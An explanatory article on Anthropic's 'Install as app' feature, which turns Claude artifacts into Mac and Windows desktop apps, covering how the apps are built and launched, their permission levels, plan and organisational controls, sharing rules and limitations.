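# Turning Claude artifacts into desktop apps without writing code

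## What Anthropic released in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Anthropic began rolling out "Install as app", a beta feature for its AI assistant, Claude. The feature takes a small tool that Claude has made in a conversation, such as a budget calculator or an order tracker, and gives it its own icon and window on a Mac or Windows computer. Anthropic's announcement, *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026), describes this as a way to create, run and share desktop apps.

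Tom's Guide covered the update for general readers two days later in Amanda Caswell's article *Claude just got a major update that lets you build your own desktop apps*. The headline adds that no coding is required, and the subheading promises useful apps from a single prompt, the written request a user gives to an AI. Caswell begins by asking readers to imagine getting a budgeting app or meal planner by describing it, then opening it straight from their computer instead of hunting through old chats. Claude had already been turning descriptions into small working tools for more than two years, so only opening them straight from the computer was new in November.

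### Artifacts before the update

Anthropic uses the word "artifact" for a self-contained piece of work, such as a page, chart or small tool, that Claude makes and shows separately from the conversation. Anthropic introduced artifacts as a preview in June 2024. Before that, someone who asked Claude for a web page got the code as text in the chat and had to copy it elsewhere to see it run. With artifacts, the working page appeared in a panel beside the chat. Engadget's *Anthropic makes it easier to create and share Claude's bite-sized Artifact apps* dates the release to August 2024, when Anthropic opened the feature to all users.

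By June 2025, Engadget could describe artifacts as small apps that Claude programs for a user's own purposes. That month Anthropic gave them a dedicated space in Claude's sidebar, with a selection of other people's projects to start from, and let artifacts call on Claude while running. According to Anthropic, early users built games whose characters remembered earlier conversations, and data tools that answered questions about an uploaded table. Users described what they wanted, and Claude wrote the code. Nobody had to handle an API key, the secret code a program normally needs to use an online service. Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps* (2025) records that Team and Enterprise customers got the same ability on 31 July 2025.

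Anthropic was already advertising artifacts as a way to make software without programming before the November update. Its earlier tutorial, *Use artifacts to visualize and create AI apps*, gives the example of a small business owner who needs to track stock, describes the workflow to Claude and gets a tool made to fit it. The phrase "no coding required" in the Tom's Guide headline is therefore accurate, but it describes artifacts in general rather than the update.

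A wider range of artifact types was one of two further changes that made artifacts practical for everyday use. On 16 September 2026, Anthropic added Claude Docs, for documents, and Claude Slides, for presentations, and brought its existing design tool into ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list artifacts, including these kinds, as available on every plan. Sheets, whiteboards, dashboards and motion graphics followed during the autumn, according to Meinecke's *What Are Claude Artifacts?*, a guide from the training company 9x.

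The other change was that artifacts can show current data. They get it through connectors, which are links that the user sets up between Claude and other services, such as email or a calendar; Anthropic's *Bring Claude to your desktop* gives Google Drive and Slack as examples. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its tool for programmers, that an artifact with connectors can fetch current information each time someone opens it, whereas an ordinary page keeps showing whatever Claude had gathered on the day it built the page. Someone could therefore open the same artifact every morning to see which orders have to go out that day.

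Anthropic justifies the update by pointing to habits of this kind. Its two examples are a meeting preparation page that regularly pulls from the user's calendar and email, and a tracker for the day's shipments. The company argues that a tool people depend on for work should open the way their other apps do and remind them when something needs attention.

### What installing an artifact adds

An installed app is an artifact that someone has installed through "Install as app". It is still the same artifact, so if its owner edits it, the app changes too. Installing it changes how the user opens it and what it can do once it is open.

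Opening an artifact used to mean going to Claude first or keeping a link to the page in a browser. This was somewhat easier than Caswell's search through the chat history suggests, because the sidebar has had a section for artifacts since June 2025, but it still took an extra step. An installed app opens from its icon. With the user's permission, it can also do things that an ordinary web page cannot, such as keeping an item in the menu bar or working with files on the computer. Anthropic published several apps by its own staff to show the range of possible uses, including an image editor and a file manager.

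Early reports differ on how close the result comes to a proper desktop program. Faisal (2026) calls the apps "Real" in the title of *Anthropic Lets Claude Artifacts Install as Real Mac and Windows Desktop Apps*. Sneddon (2026), in *Claude's desktop app can now make and install apps*, an article for the Linux news site OMG! Ubuntu, calls them only "standalone(ish)".

A native app is written with the tools and interface components of one operating system. A native Mac app, for instance, uses the buttons and menus that Apple supplies. Electron is a framework that runs web pages as desktop programs using a built-in copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Many familiar desktop programs use Electron. Windows Latest's *Claude app for Windows* (2024) names Slack as one that works well, and reports that Anthropic's own Windows program also used Electron. That program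 loaded the Claude website in its bundled copy of Chromium and could take up more than 200 megabytes after some use. Because an artifact is a web page, an artifact installed as an app has more in common with Electron programs than with native ones.

### From a written request to an icon

Anthropic advises people to start by describing the problem they want to solve, more than a finished design, and then to let Claude help refine it. Someone who ships parcels might explain where orders come in, which count as urgent and what the screen should show first thing in the morning. Claude writes the code and displays the working page as an artifact.

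The user then tests the page by clicking through it and describes any problems in plain words, and Claude revises it. Caswell's "single prompt" may be enough for a timer. Anthropic's tutorial describes a working prototype after "a few turns", which is probably the better guide for anything that has to fit a person's actual work. The user can do all of this on a different computer from the one that will run the app, since Claude synchronises conversations across a user's devices.

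Installation does need that computer, along with the Claude desktop app, Anthropic's main Claude program for Mac and Windows. The user opens the artifact in the app and chooses "Install as app". Published instructions differ on where to find this option. Faisal, writing the day after the launch, puts it in the Share menu, while Meinecke puts it in the title menu, which opens from the artifact's name. Meinecke's directions are the better place to start because they are more specific, naming both the desktop app and the menu. A user who doesn't find the option there can try the Share control, since the page header that Anthropic describes for artifacts in a browser has both.

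After that, the user has little left to do. Developers who distribute a desktop program normally have to package it, bundling its files into something a computer can install, and sign it, adding a digital signature that lets the operating system identify the publisher. Faisal reports that Anthropic does both. *Claude macht Artifacts zu Desktop-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that draws on Anthropic's Help Center, says the new app appears in a folder named "Claude Apps" on a Mac and in the Start menu on Windows. The app runs through the user's existing Claude account, with no separate login. At first it can do only what it could do in a browser, and it must ask permission to do more.

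The owner changes the app the same way they made it, by asking Claude to edit the artifact. The installed app then updates without being reinstalled. If several people can edit the artifact, a colleague's edits also update the app.

### Plans and requirements

"Install as app" is available on all of Claude's plans, which Foroudian's *Claude install artifacts as apps* lists as Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise. The cheapest paid plan, Pro, costs $17 a month billed annually or $20 billed monthly.

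Availability on a plan does not always mean that the feature is switched on. Cornelißen sets out the defaults for organisations:

- On the Team plan, members can install apps from the start, but full computer access, the highest permission level, is off.
- On the Enterprise plan, the whole feature is off until an owner of the organisation's account turns it on in the settings for artifacts.
- Companies that manage their staff's computers centrally can also control the feature through device policies. If a device policy and the organisation's settings disagree, the stricter one applies.

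An employee who reads that the feature is on every plan may therefore not find the option, because an administrator has chosen to keep it off or hasn't made a choice.

The feature requires version 6.28899.0 or later of the Claude desktop app. Cornelißen takes this figure from the Help Center, and Faisal and Foroudian also give it. That version was new at the launch, so anyone who had not updated recently would have had to do so first. According to Anthropic, the desktop app itself requires macOS 13 or later, or Windows 10 or later.

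The requirement that matters more in daily use is an internet connection and a signed-in Claude account every time the app opens, even if the app does nothing online. Faisal points out that an app the user has already built and installed will not start without both. A user can share an installed app, but Sneddon notes that the recipient must have Claude and their own account.

### What the beta leaves out

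Installed apps do not run on Linux, on the web or on mobile devices. Anthropic does offer a Claude desktop app for Ubuntu and Debian, two widely used versions of Linux, but still labels it a beta and lists other features it lacks. According to the Help Center, Anthropic does not support installed apps on Linux "at launch", which Sneddon observes could mean that support will come later or never. Other Claude features have reached Linux late, so there is some reason to hope this one will too.

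Artifacts that start from the Docs, Slides or Sheets templates cannot become apps on any system. These templates open in their own editors and produce documents, presentations and spreadsheets, for which people mostly have programs already. Meinecke recommends installing dashboards and says that users can install any artifact they use every day, but that is too broad given these exclusions. Foroudian's wording implies that other templates are excluded too, so it is uncertain whether a dashboard made from Anthropic's dashboard template qualifies. A dashboard that Claude writes as an ordinary page should qualify.

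Cornelißen adds two exclusions that most reports missed. Older artifacts do not qualify, though Cornelißen gives no cut-off date, and neither do "Live Artifacts" from Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks on a user's behalf. People who have relied on the same artifact since 2025 have the most reason to want an icon for it, but they may have to ask Claude to build it again.

The last group of exclusions applies to organisations. Customers on the HIPAA-ready version of Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which is for processing patient health information protected by the American law HIPAA, cannot use "Install as app" at all. Organisations with what Faisal and Foroudian call hybrid deployments cannot use it either. Companies that have a zero-data-retention agreement for Claude Code, under which Anthropic does not keep their data, can install apps once an owner has turned on both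 artifacts and the new feature, but the agreement does not cover the apps. Cornelißen advises these companies to establish what data would pass through the apps before anyone turns the feature on.

### How use counts towards a plan's limits

Every Claude plan limits how much a person can use Claude in a given period. Anthropic says that requests an installed app makes to Claude count towards the limits of the user's plan. Foroudian says instead that each installation counts. This looks like a misreading, since Faisal and Cornelißen both report the same rule as Anthropic.

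The distinction matters to anyone on the Free plan because it affects how quickly they use up their allowance. Building any app uses some of it, because Claude has to write the code, and Anthropic warns that a styled page uses more than the same content as plain text. After that, only apps that call Claude use more. A timer or a unit converter doesn't need to, so under Anthropic's rule its owner could open it a hundred times a day without using any of the allowance. An app that asks Claude to summarise the morning's email uses some for each summary. If several people share an artifact that calls Claude, each person's use counts against their own limits, not the maker's, according to Meinecke.

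### Since the launch

The feature was still in beta at the end of November. Foroudian, writing on 30 November, gives the same minimum version as Faisal did on 25 November, and the same exclusions for HIPAA-ready organisations and document templates. Anthropic has set no date for a full release. Its announcements of 30 November and 2 December were about other products, including a beta of Claude projects for Team and Enterprise customers and a way to run Claude in a customer's own data centre.

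## How an installed app is built and run

*A Closer Look at Claude’s Mac “Apps”* is the most detailed public account so far of how an installed app works. Federico Viticci of the Apple news site MacStories published it on 25 November 2026, the day after the launch. Viticci made a small tool on a Mac, installed it, and had its files inspected.

### Making Storage Lens

Viticci wanted a tool to show what was using up space on the Mac's disk, with a companion item in the menu bar. In a single sentence, Viticci first asked Claude to make an artifact that analyses disk space, with a "stunning native Liquid Glass UI", and to install it in the Dock, the row of app icons at the edge of a Mac's screen. Liquid Glass is the translucent style that Apple gave its operating systems in 2025. Viticci calls the request "pure vibe coding", which means describing a result and leaving the programming to the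 AI.

A few minutes later, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 had built a working app and put it in the Dock. Viticci was not impressed. The request may be part of the reason, since it described the tool's appearance in more detail than its contents and never mentioned the menu bar item. Viticci then kept asking for changes until the tool, Storage Lens, was finished.

All of this can happen in an ordinary conversation with Claude, without Claude Code. Viticci didn't have to look for the "Install as app" option because the request told Claude to install the result. Claude offers a preview and an installation step, with a short animation as the icon arrives in the Dock. Like Faisal, Chris (2026) reports that "Install as app" is in the Share menu, in *Claude macht aus Artefakten eigenständige Mac-Apps*, an article for the German site ifun.de.

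While Claude worked, Viticci noticed that it kept editing one file, index.html. HTML is the language that gives a web page its content and structure. Most pages also need CSS, which controls their appearance, and JavaScript, which makes buttons and charts respond. Larger websites usually keep these in separate files, but Storage Lens is a single HTML file. It also uses no outside frameworks, such as React, a popular set of ready-made code for building interfaces. Claude could have used React, since Anthropic listed it among artifacts' features in June 2025.

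When everything is in one file, Claude can change a few lines and show the result straight away. For a native Mac app written in Swift, Apple's main programming language, the developer's tools must first turn the code into a program.

Claude could not literally meet the request for a "native" Liquid Glass interface, because a web page does not use Apple's own interface components. Tsai (2026), in *Claude's "Mac App" Artifacts*, quotes Viticci's finding that the effect is "faked with CSS". The difference may be slight on screen, but it would show if Apple changed the style. A native app that uses Apple's components can pick up much of the new look from the system, while Storage Lens would keep the old look until someone asked Claude to revise it.

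### What is inside the app

When Storage Lens was done, Viticci asked Claude Code to explain how "the other Claude" had built it. Claude Code took apart the bundle, the folder that macOS presents to the user as a single app. In a native app, the bundle contains the program itself. In an ordinary Electron app, it contains the web page and a complete browser to display it. Claude Code found neither in Storage Lens. The bundle was only about 900 KB in size, held no web code, and consisted of three pieces:

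- **A launcher of 51 KB.** This small program starts when the user opens the app. It is written in Objective-C, an older Apple programming language, and relies only on two of Apple's basic code libraries.
- **A notification helper of 80 KB.** This second program uses Apple's system for showing notifications.
- **An icon.** By subtraction, the picture accounts for most of the 900 KB.

The launcher finds the Claude desktop app and loads the copy of Electron inside it. Nothing in this list measures disk space, so a launcher for a budget calculator could be almost the same program.

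The helper probably exists so that notifications appear under Storage Lens's name and icon, since macOS labels each notification with the app that sent it. According to Claude Code, the helper runs only if a signed copy of the Claude desktop app started it. This check makes it harder for another program to use the helper to send notifications as Storage Lens.

This breakdown is one AI tool's description of an app that another AI session made, so it may not be fully reliable. The sizes and the list of libraries are easy to get right because standard Mac commands print them. Describing what happens when the app runs takes more interpretation, but Viticci also reports that the apps work only while the main Claude program is running. *Claude now lets you vibe code HTML Mac “apps”* (Snell, 2026) also describes a system that sends commands back through the Claude desktop app, but Snell credits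 Viticci with working this out, so the two articles amount to one investigation.

### What happens when the user opens it

Each Electron program normally includes its own copy of Chromium, so every one that is open adds another running Chromium, which can slow a computer down (Manual do Usuário, *Why doesn’t Anthropic use Claude to make a good Claude desktop app?*). The Claude desktop app is an Electron program too. Gruber (2026), writing on the Apple blog Daring Fireball, remembers its first Mac version, from October 2024, as an "Electron clunker". Any Mac with Claude therefore already has a copy of Chromium, and installed apps use that copy.

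For Storage Lens, opening the app works like this:

1. The user clicks the icon, and macOS starts the launcher as it would start any other program.
2. The launcher finds the Claude desktop app in the Mac's main Applications folder and loads Claude's copy of Electron.
3. Claude's Chromium process opens a window and displays the HTML page in it.
4. When the page needs something from the computer, the Claude desktop app carries out the action and returns the result.

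Claude Code calls the technique in the second step an "app shim". A shim is a small piece of software that connects two others. Google Chrome does something similar when someone installs a website as an app on a Mac. The website gets an icon and a window, and Chrome runs it in the background.

The fourth step lets a web page work as a disk tool. Suppose the user wants to know how much space the Downloads folder takes up. Browsers prevent ordinary web pages from going through someone's disk, because otherwise any website could do it. In an installed app, the page can send the request to the Claude desktop app. If the user has given permission, Claude reads the folder and sends the sizes back, and the page draws them as a chart.

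Viticci writes that the Claude desktop app handles "every action" this way. That is true in that Claude's Chromium process runs the page, but not every click needs a separate request. Once the folder sizes are on the screen, JavaScript in the page can sort them from largest to smallest without another request.

The Claude desktop app also handles macOS permissions such as Full Disk Access, which lets a program read files the system otherwise protects. The user has to give this access to Claude itself, which Tsai criticises on security grounds.

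In these steps, "Claude" means the program on the user's computer, not the AI model. Opus 5.5 wrote the page, including the JavaScript that measures a folder. That code runs the same way each time, with help from the desktop program and without using the model. Storage Lens would use a model again only if someone added a feature that called one, such as a button to explain what an unfamiliar folder is for.

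Anthropic's reasons for keeping the page and the computer apart date from the first artifacts. Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts* quotes members of the original team from 2024, whose biggest challenge was building a secure sandbox, a closed-off space for running AI-written code. They put each artifact in an isolated browser frame, so that a malicious one could not interfere with the user's main Claude session, and restricted its access to the network. An installed app starts with similar limits. Its requests go through the Claude desktop app, so Anthropic can check them in one place before anything happens on the computer.

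Viticci compares the feature with Glaze, a product from the software company Raycast that makes desktop apps from web pages without sharing Claude's browser. Glaze displays its apps in WKWebView, the browser component built into macOS, and wraps them in a shell written in Swift. It has since let its apps include native Swift code too, and Viticci expects Anthropic to do the same. WKWebView exists only on Apple's systems, but Electron runs on both Mac and Windows. Anthropic can therefore offer the same artifact on both without having Claude write it twice.

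### Where the apps are stored

On a Mac, the "Claude Apps" folder holds the apps a user has made and those received from other people. It is inside the Applications folder in the user's own account, not the main one shared by everyone on the computer. Programs can usually add files there without an administrator's password, and other users of the Mac don't see the apps among their own.

Spotlight, the Mac's search tool, indexes the folder, so typing "Storage Lens" brings up the app. The user can also keep it in the Dock. Neither feature depends on how much of the program is inside the bundle. An app on macOS needs a name, an icon and something to start, and the small launcher is enough for the last of these. Viticci likens this to Shortcuts, Apple's automation tool, which can also place an individual shortcut in the Dock as if it were an app.

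Viticci, quoted by Snell, points out that the installed apps go through neither the App Store nor notarisation, Apple's automated check of software distributed outside the store.

The bundle contains no web code, so deleting it should remove the icon and the launcher but leave the artifact in the user's Claude account. The user could then install the app again. On a new computer, signing in to Claude should bring back the artifacts, but the user would have to reinstall each app.

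### How edits reach the installed app

If the page isn't in the bundle, the Claude desktop app probably fetches it from the web when someone opens the installed app. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, when a programmer asks for an artifact there, Claude writes the page to a file in a temporary folder and then publishes it at a web address, where Anthropic keeps it private until the owner shares it. An artifact from an ordinary conversation also has a web address, so the published version is probably the master copy.

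This would explain why an installed app needs an internet connection to open even when all its work happens on the computer, as with Storage Lens. It also fits the automatic updates. If the owner asks Claude for a button that hides small files, Claude edits index.html and saves a new version of the artifact, which Storage Lens then displays. The launcher, helper and icon can stay the same. The developer of a conventional desktop program would have to build a new version and get it onto each user's computer.

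According to Anthropic, Claude asks the user to grant permissions again after every update.

Installed apps also change when Anthropic updates the Claude desktop app. They all use its copy of Electron, so a newer version of Chromium, with its security fixes, reaches every app at once. But a fault in one Claude release could also break all of them, including apps that nobody has edited for months.

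### How an app uses Claude and connectors

Some installed apps need the AI model as well as the desktop program. Among Anthropic's own examples, Vitals displays the computer's performance in the menu bar, and nothing in its description calls for a model. Tern is a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. It can run commands without a model but needs Claude to explain them. Sift also needs the model for some of its work, since Anthropic describes it as setting up rules for folders and using Claude to keep files organised.

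The page sends the model a request, much like a message typed into the chat. In Tern, the request might contain an error message and a question about what went wrong. It goes to Anthropic's servers under the user's Claude account, the model writes an answer, and the page displays it. Anything the page includes in the request leaves the computer, so a disk tool that queried Claude about an unfamiliar folder would have to send at least the folder's name.

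Cornelißen notes that the page needs no API key of its own. If it contained one, anyone who received a shared copy could take the key and use Claude at the maker's expense.

Artifacts gained these abilities gradually. When they were first able to call Claude, in June 2025, they could exchange only text with it. They could not contact outside services, and they had no persistent storage, so a budgeting tool would lose its entries when the user closed the page. On 21 October 2025, Anthropic added persistent storage and support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other services, on which Claude's connectors are built. Both features help make an artifact worth installing, and they were available a year before artifacts could be installed.

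An installed app uses connectors much as Claude does in a conversation. For example, when the user opens a meeting preparation page, the page can fetch the day's appointments through the calendar connector the user has already set up and arrange them next to the relevant emails. The page never handles the user's calendar or email password. A colleague who opens the same app should see their own appointments if they have also set up a calendar connector.

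### Why the apps need the Claude desktop app

If someone removed the Claude desktop app from the Mac, the Storage Lens icon could stay in the Dock, but clicking it would do nothing because the launcher would have no copy of Electron to load. Opening the HTML file in an ordinary browser might produce a window that looks right, but the page couldn't measure the disk because Claude does that. For the same reason, Claude has to be running as well as installed.

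Anthropic could have put the page and a copy of Electron into each bundle, as Electron developers conventionally do. Simple apps, such as a timer, would then have worked offline and without an account. But each app would have been larger, usually by more than a hundred megabytes, and would have needed its own browser updates. Apps that used the model or a connector would still have required a Claude account. Viticci sees both "clever engineering" and a lock-in strategy in the design Anthropic chose.

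### The Windows version

Nobody appears to have published a comparable breakdown of an installed app on Windows. The visible behaviour is similar, except that an app puts its item in the system tray (the small icons beside the clock) instead of a menu bar. The Claude desktop app for Windows was also an Electron program when Windows Latest examined it in 2024.

Windows apps therefore probably share Claude's browser as well. They can't use the same small programs as Viticci's bundle, because those depend on Apple's libraries. Windows may not need such a launcher, since a Start menu entry can be a shortcut that starts an existing program and tells it what to open. Until someone takes a Windows app apart, the sizes and components of Storage Lens apply only to the Mac.

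## What an installed app may do on the computer

A newly installed app can do no more on the computer than a web page can. Anthropic allows two higher levels of access, app permissions and full computer access, but the app has to ask the user first. Full computer access also depends on who made the app and on the user's Claude plan.

### The default level

By default, Anthropic limits an installed app to what it could do in a browser. That is enough for a unit converter, a mortgage calculator or a timer. The app can work with whatever the user types into it, but it can't look through the Documents folder or start another program. If it needs a file, the user has to select the file, as they would when attaching a document to an email in a browser.

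These limits apply to the computer. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* describes separate approvals for online services. The first time an artifact needs a connector, Claude shows which services and tools the artifact will use and asks the user to approve them. The user can turn off individual tools, for example to let a meeting preparation page read appointments but not create them. Artifacts can't use connector tools that need the user's approval for every action. A new artifact also needs the user's approval before it uses Claude for the first time.

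Connectors can change things as well as read them. An app with no special permissions on the computer could still post a message in Slack if the user had approved the tool for posting.

Artifacts can also store data between sessions. Personal storage keeps each person's entries private, while shared storage shows the same data to everyone who uses the artifact. The artifact's builder chooses which kind to use for each piece of data. Claude displays a notice the first time someone uses an artifact with shared storage, and Anthropic advises people to check before they enter anything sensitive. The Free plan includes neither storage nor connectors for artifacts.

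### App permissions

The middle level covers what Anthropic calls "common features that Claude can tightly control". Most of them help an app get the user's attention or stay within reach while the user is doing something else:

- **Notifications.** An order tracker can show an alert at three o'clock if a parcel still has to go out that day.
- **Global keyboard shortcuts.** A note-taking app can respond to a key combination while the user is working in another program.
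- **Always-on-top windows.** A timer can stay visible above a presentation.
- **Menu bar and system tray items.** A small icon can show the next appointment without an open window.

The app has to request each feature separately, and the user answers "Allow" or "Don't allow". Someone could let a timer send notifications but refuse to let it float above other windows.

An app with permission to stay above other windows can also read the position of the mouse pointer on the user's screens, according to InternetUA's *Claude запускає власні програми на Mac і Windows* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Anthropic's Help Center. This has harmless uses, such as a floating toolbar that moves aside when the pointer comes near. The coordinates alone don't reveal what is on the screen or what the user types. But an app that recorded them could work out when someone was at the computer, which few people would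 expect a floating clock to be able to do.

Cornelißen sensibly recommends starting with an app that needs only the default level of permissions. One of the two examples, a timer in the menu bar, doesn't fit this advice, because Cornelißen's table of permissions puts menu bar items in the middle level. A timer in an ordinary window would be a better first app, as would the other example, an overview that gets its information from a connector.

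### Full computer access

An app with full computer access can run programs and read, change or delete files "without asking each time", in Anthropic's words. The user approves the app as a whole. Someone who gives this access to a tool for tidying the Downloads folder also lets it read the tax returns in Documents. Anthropic's three access levels include no intermediate option, such as access to a single folder.

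Several of the apps that Anthropic's staff made would be of little use without full access. Phosphor, the file manager, has to read the user's files, Sift has to move them, and Tern, the terminal, has to run commands. Linnet, the image editor, could probably work at the default level if the user opened and saved one picture at a time. Vitals, which displays figures on the computer's performance, may need full access too. Its menu bar item needs only an app permission, but none of the published lists of app permissions includes measuring performance.

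Mac users could easily confuse full computer access, which is Anthropic's permission for one installed app, with Full Disk Access, which is Apple's permission for the Claude desktop app. Tsai points out that the Claude desktop app can then pass Full Disk Access on to the installed apps. A tool that measures the whole disk may need both permissions.

### Who can receive full access

Users can give full access to apps they made themselves and, on the Team and Enterprise plans, to apps made within their organisation. On the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, everyone else counts as an outsider, so an app shared by an acquaintance usually can't get full access, according to InternetUA. Under this rule, two people in the same household with separate Pro accounts are outsiders to each other.

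The published rule restricts only the highest level. A friend's timer can still ask to send notifications or sit in the menu bar.

Anthropic's own demonstration apps seem to fall under the same restriction. An Anthropic employee made Phosphor, so a Pro user who opens it from Anthropic's link neither made it nor shares an organisation with the person who did. Unless Anthropic makes an exception for apps made by its staff, that user would need to make their own version before it could manage any files.

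Authorship matters because Anthropic does not review apps before people install them. It advises users to give an app full access only if they trust everyone who wrote its code. Trusting the artifact's owner is not enough, since other people may have edited the artifact and the owner may have copied some of the code from elsewhere.

Anthropic tells users who want a personal version of an artifact published from a chat before 16 September 2026 to copy its code, paste it into a new chat and describe the changes. Claude would probably treat the result as an app the user made, even if a stranger had written nearly all of it. Anthropic warns people to treat such code like a file from an unknown sender. The user has to judge where the code came from, because Claude can only check whose artifact it is.

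Cornelißen reports that Claude for Teachers and K-12 organisations (primary and secondary schools) do not offer full access, even for apps that users made themselves.

### Controls for organisations

Administrators on the Team and Enterprise plans can turn app permissions and full access on or off for their whole organisation, according to Anthropic. Foroudian and Cornelißen add that administrators can turn off "Install as app". A company could therefore let its staff install apps but keep every app at the default level.

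For the starting positions of these switches, the public evidence is two summaries of the Help Center, by Cornelißen and InternetUA. The two agree on the main points:

| Plan | "Install as app" at the start | Apps that can receive full access |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Max, Ultra | On | The user's own |
| Team | On | None until an administrator allows it, then the user's own and those made in the organisation |
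| Enterprise | Off until an owner turns it on | If the organisation allows it, the user's own and those made in the organisation |

InternetUA writes that only an administrator can grant full access on the Team plan, but this probably combines two steps. Anthropic describes the administrator's control as a switch for the organisation, and says that users choose permissions for each app. An administrator would thus decide whether members may give full access, and each member would then decide for each app. Neither summary gives the Team default for app permissions, but they are probably on, because both summaries list only full access as off.

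According to both summaries, the whole feature is off by default for Enterprise, but they don't agree on what happens to the two higher levels when an owner turns it on. An owner should check both switches before telling staff that the feature is available.

#### When settings disagree

Anthropic's documentation seems to give conflicting rules for device policies, which companies set on the computers themselves. Cornelißen reports that for installed apps, the stricter setting applies. For a group of other settings, including automatic updates, the policy on the computer takes precedence even if it is less strict, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop*.

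Suppose an organisation turns full access off, but an old policy on one laptop allows it. The laptop's user could not give an app full access under the rule Cornelißen reports, but could under the rule for automatic updates. Cornelißen's version is more likely to be right for installed apps, because it comes from Help Center pages that cover them, while the configuration page does not mention them. It would still be safer for an administrator to test one computer before relying on either rule.

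Device policies also matter because people can have more than one Claude account. Anthropic notes that the organisation settings on its configuration page are tied to the work account and do not apply to a personal one. If the settings for installed apps work the same way, an employee could sign in to a personal account on a work laptop, make an app there and give it full access. Companies can prevent this with a device policy that accepts only accounts from listed organisations. Enterprise owners can set a similar restriction in their online settings, but anyone using the computer can remove it.

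The same page describes a list of folders that an administrator can allow, but nothing in the description suggests that the list restricts an installed app with full access. Anthropic describes it as a control on the folders that users can open in Cowork. Its "Read only" option restricts Claude's own file tools, but in the part of the desktop app for programming, commands can still change a folder marked this way.

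#### Sharing and connectors

Artifacts are private by default on every plan. On Team and Enterprise plans, they also stay inside the organisation by default, and an owner decides whether members may share them outside it, according to Anthropic's guide to sharing. An owner can separately stop all artifacts in the organisation from using connectors.

Cornelißen is more concerned about the ordinary Team setup, in which any member can build an app that reads calendars and email and then share it with colleagues. Sharing the app doesn't expose its maker's calendar, but the team may end up relying on many small tools that nobody keeps track of. Cornelißen suggests a short set of rules on who may share apps and which connectors they may use, with full access left off.

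### Permission for one version

When a user clicks "Allow", the permission applies only to the current version of the app. Claude asks again after every update, even if the user made the update and it only changed the color of a heading. Someone who is still adjusting the layout can avoid many of these requests by finishing that work before giving the app any permissions.

The rule is more useful for apps that several people can edit. A colleague's changes reach the user's computer automatically, so an app that was harmless yesterday could contain different code today. The new request lets the user ask the colleague what changed before the new code can access any files. Anthropic is more lenient with connectors. Once a user has approved them for an artifact, the approval applies to later uses.

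Anthropic discloses one exception. If part of an app comes from another website, that part can change without a new request. Web pages often load ready-made code from other sites each time they open. A photo tool, for instance, might use another site's code to read the date stored in each picture. If the site's owner rewrites that code, the artifact stays the same, so Claude does not ask for permission again. An app with full access would then run the new code with that access, even though the user clicked "Allow" before the code was written.

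A user can reduce this risk by asking Claude to put all the code in the page itself, as it did for Viticci's Storage Lens. The exception matters most for code because new information, such as today's appointments, also arrives without a request but doesn't normally change what the app does with the user's files.

### Taking permission back

A user can withdraw permission from within the installed app. On a Mac, they click the app's name in the menu bar, and on Windows they right-click the app's title bar. Both open a menu with a "Permissions" item.

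Turning off full access stops any programs the app has started, InternetUA reports, but it does not undo changes to files, such as the reorganisation of a folder. The user can recover a deleted file only from a backup or the Bin. Turning off access also can't recall information that has already left the computer, such as document contents the app sent to Claude or posted in Slack.

Loss of access to a shared app, which can happen when its owner stops sharing it or someone leaves the organisation, takes effect more slowly. InternetUA reports that programs the app has started may then take up to 20 minutes to stop. It gives no reason for the figure, which comes from the Help Center via another Ukrainian outlet, RBC-Ukraine. Possibly the Claude desktop app checks only periodically whether the user still has access.

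A twenty-minute delay hardly matters for a timer, but a program that is changing files could rename or delete thousands of them in that time. To stop it, anyone at the computer can turn off full access in the Permissions menu instead of waiting for the loss of access to take effect.

### One photo-renaming tool, three makers

InternetUA mentions a tool for renaming photos as one possible installed app. Someone with 800 holiday pictures with names like IMG_4021 might want it to put the date at the start of each name. How much the tool can help depends on who made it.

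An app needs permission to reach the user's files even if the user made it. For example, a user with a Pro plan asks Claude for a tool that renames the files in the Pictures folder, then installs it. The tool opens but can't reach the folder, so it requests full access. The user clicks "Allow", and the tool renames all 800 files. When the user later asks Claude to add the name of the town to each file name, the change creates a new version of the tool, and Claude asks for permission again before the tool can continue.

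If the new names are wrong, withdrawing permission won't restore the old ones. It would be safer to try the tool on a copy of the folder first, or to ask Claude to make the tool save a list of the old names.

If a friend on a personal plan makes a tool and shares it, the user can install it. The tool may request permission to send a notification when it has finished, but it can't get full access because the friend is an outsider. The user can't approve full access even after reading all the code and finding nothing wrong with it.

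If the friend designed the tool to work as a web page, the user could still select the photos by hand and download renamed copies, leaving the originals unchanged. Otherwise, the user can describe the tool to Claude and ask for their own version. They could also paste the friend's code into a new chat, which would probably make full access available, but they would then be trusting the friend's code as if it were their own.

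**A colleague on the same Team plan made the app.** With the default settings, the colleague's version, like the friend's, can't get full access, because it is off for the whole organisation. The same applies to a version the user makes with their own Team account. Once an administrator allows full access, the colleague's app can request it, and the user can agree or refuse.

If the colleague improves the tool, the user gets the new version automatically and Claude asks again. If the colleague stops sharing it partway through a batch, the renaming could continue for up to 20 minutes. If the tool gets its date-reading code from another website, that code could change at any time without Claude asking either of them.

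## The case that people can now make their own software

Someone with 800 holiday pictures can say what a renaming tool should do without knowing any programming: put the date first, keep the rest of the name and leave the originals alone. Until recently, that description was of little use without a developer to write the program, package it for Mac or Windows and publish it. Claude could already write the code before November, and "Install as app" now handles the packaging and publishing. On this view, people who know what a tool should do can now make it without a developer.

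The benefit is greatest for tools that no company would sell. A developer needs enough paying customers, so most commercial software covers needs that many people share. In *I Built It Instead*, Paterson (2026) describes an iPhone fasting app whose subscription renewed for £68. Paterson used perhaps a tenth of the app, mainly a timer and a light that turned green at the target, and resented "paying for everyone else's needs".

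Tools people make themselves are also easier to change. An artifact's owner can ask Claude for a new button and the installed app updates itself, while a user of a commercial program can ask the company for one and wait. Viticci has long expected an AI company to use its models' coding ability to disrupt the App Store, and he considers the new feature Anthropic's first step in that direction.

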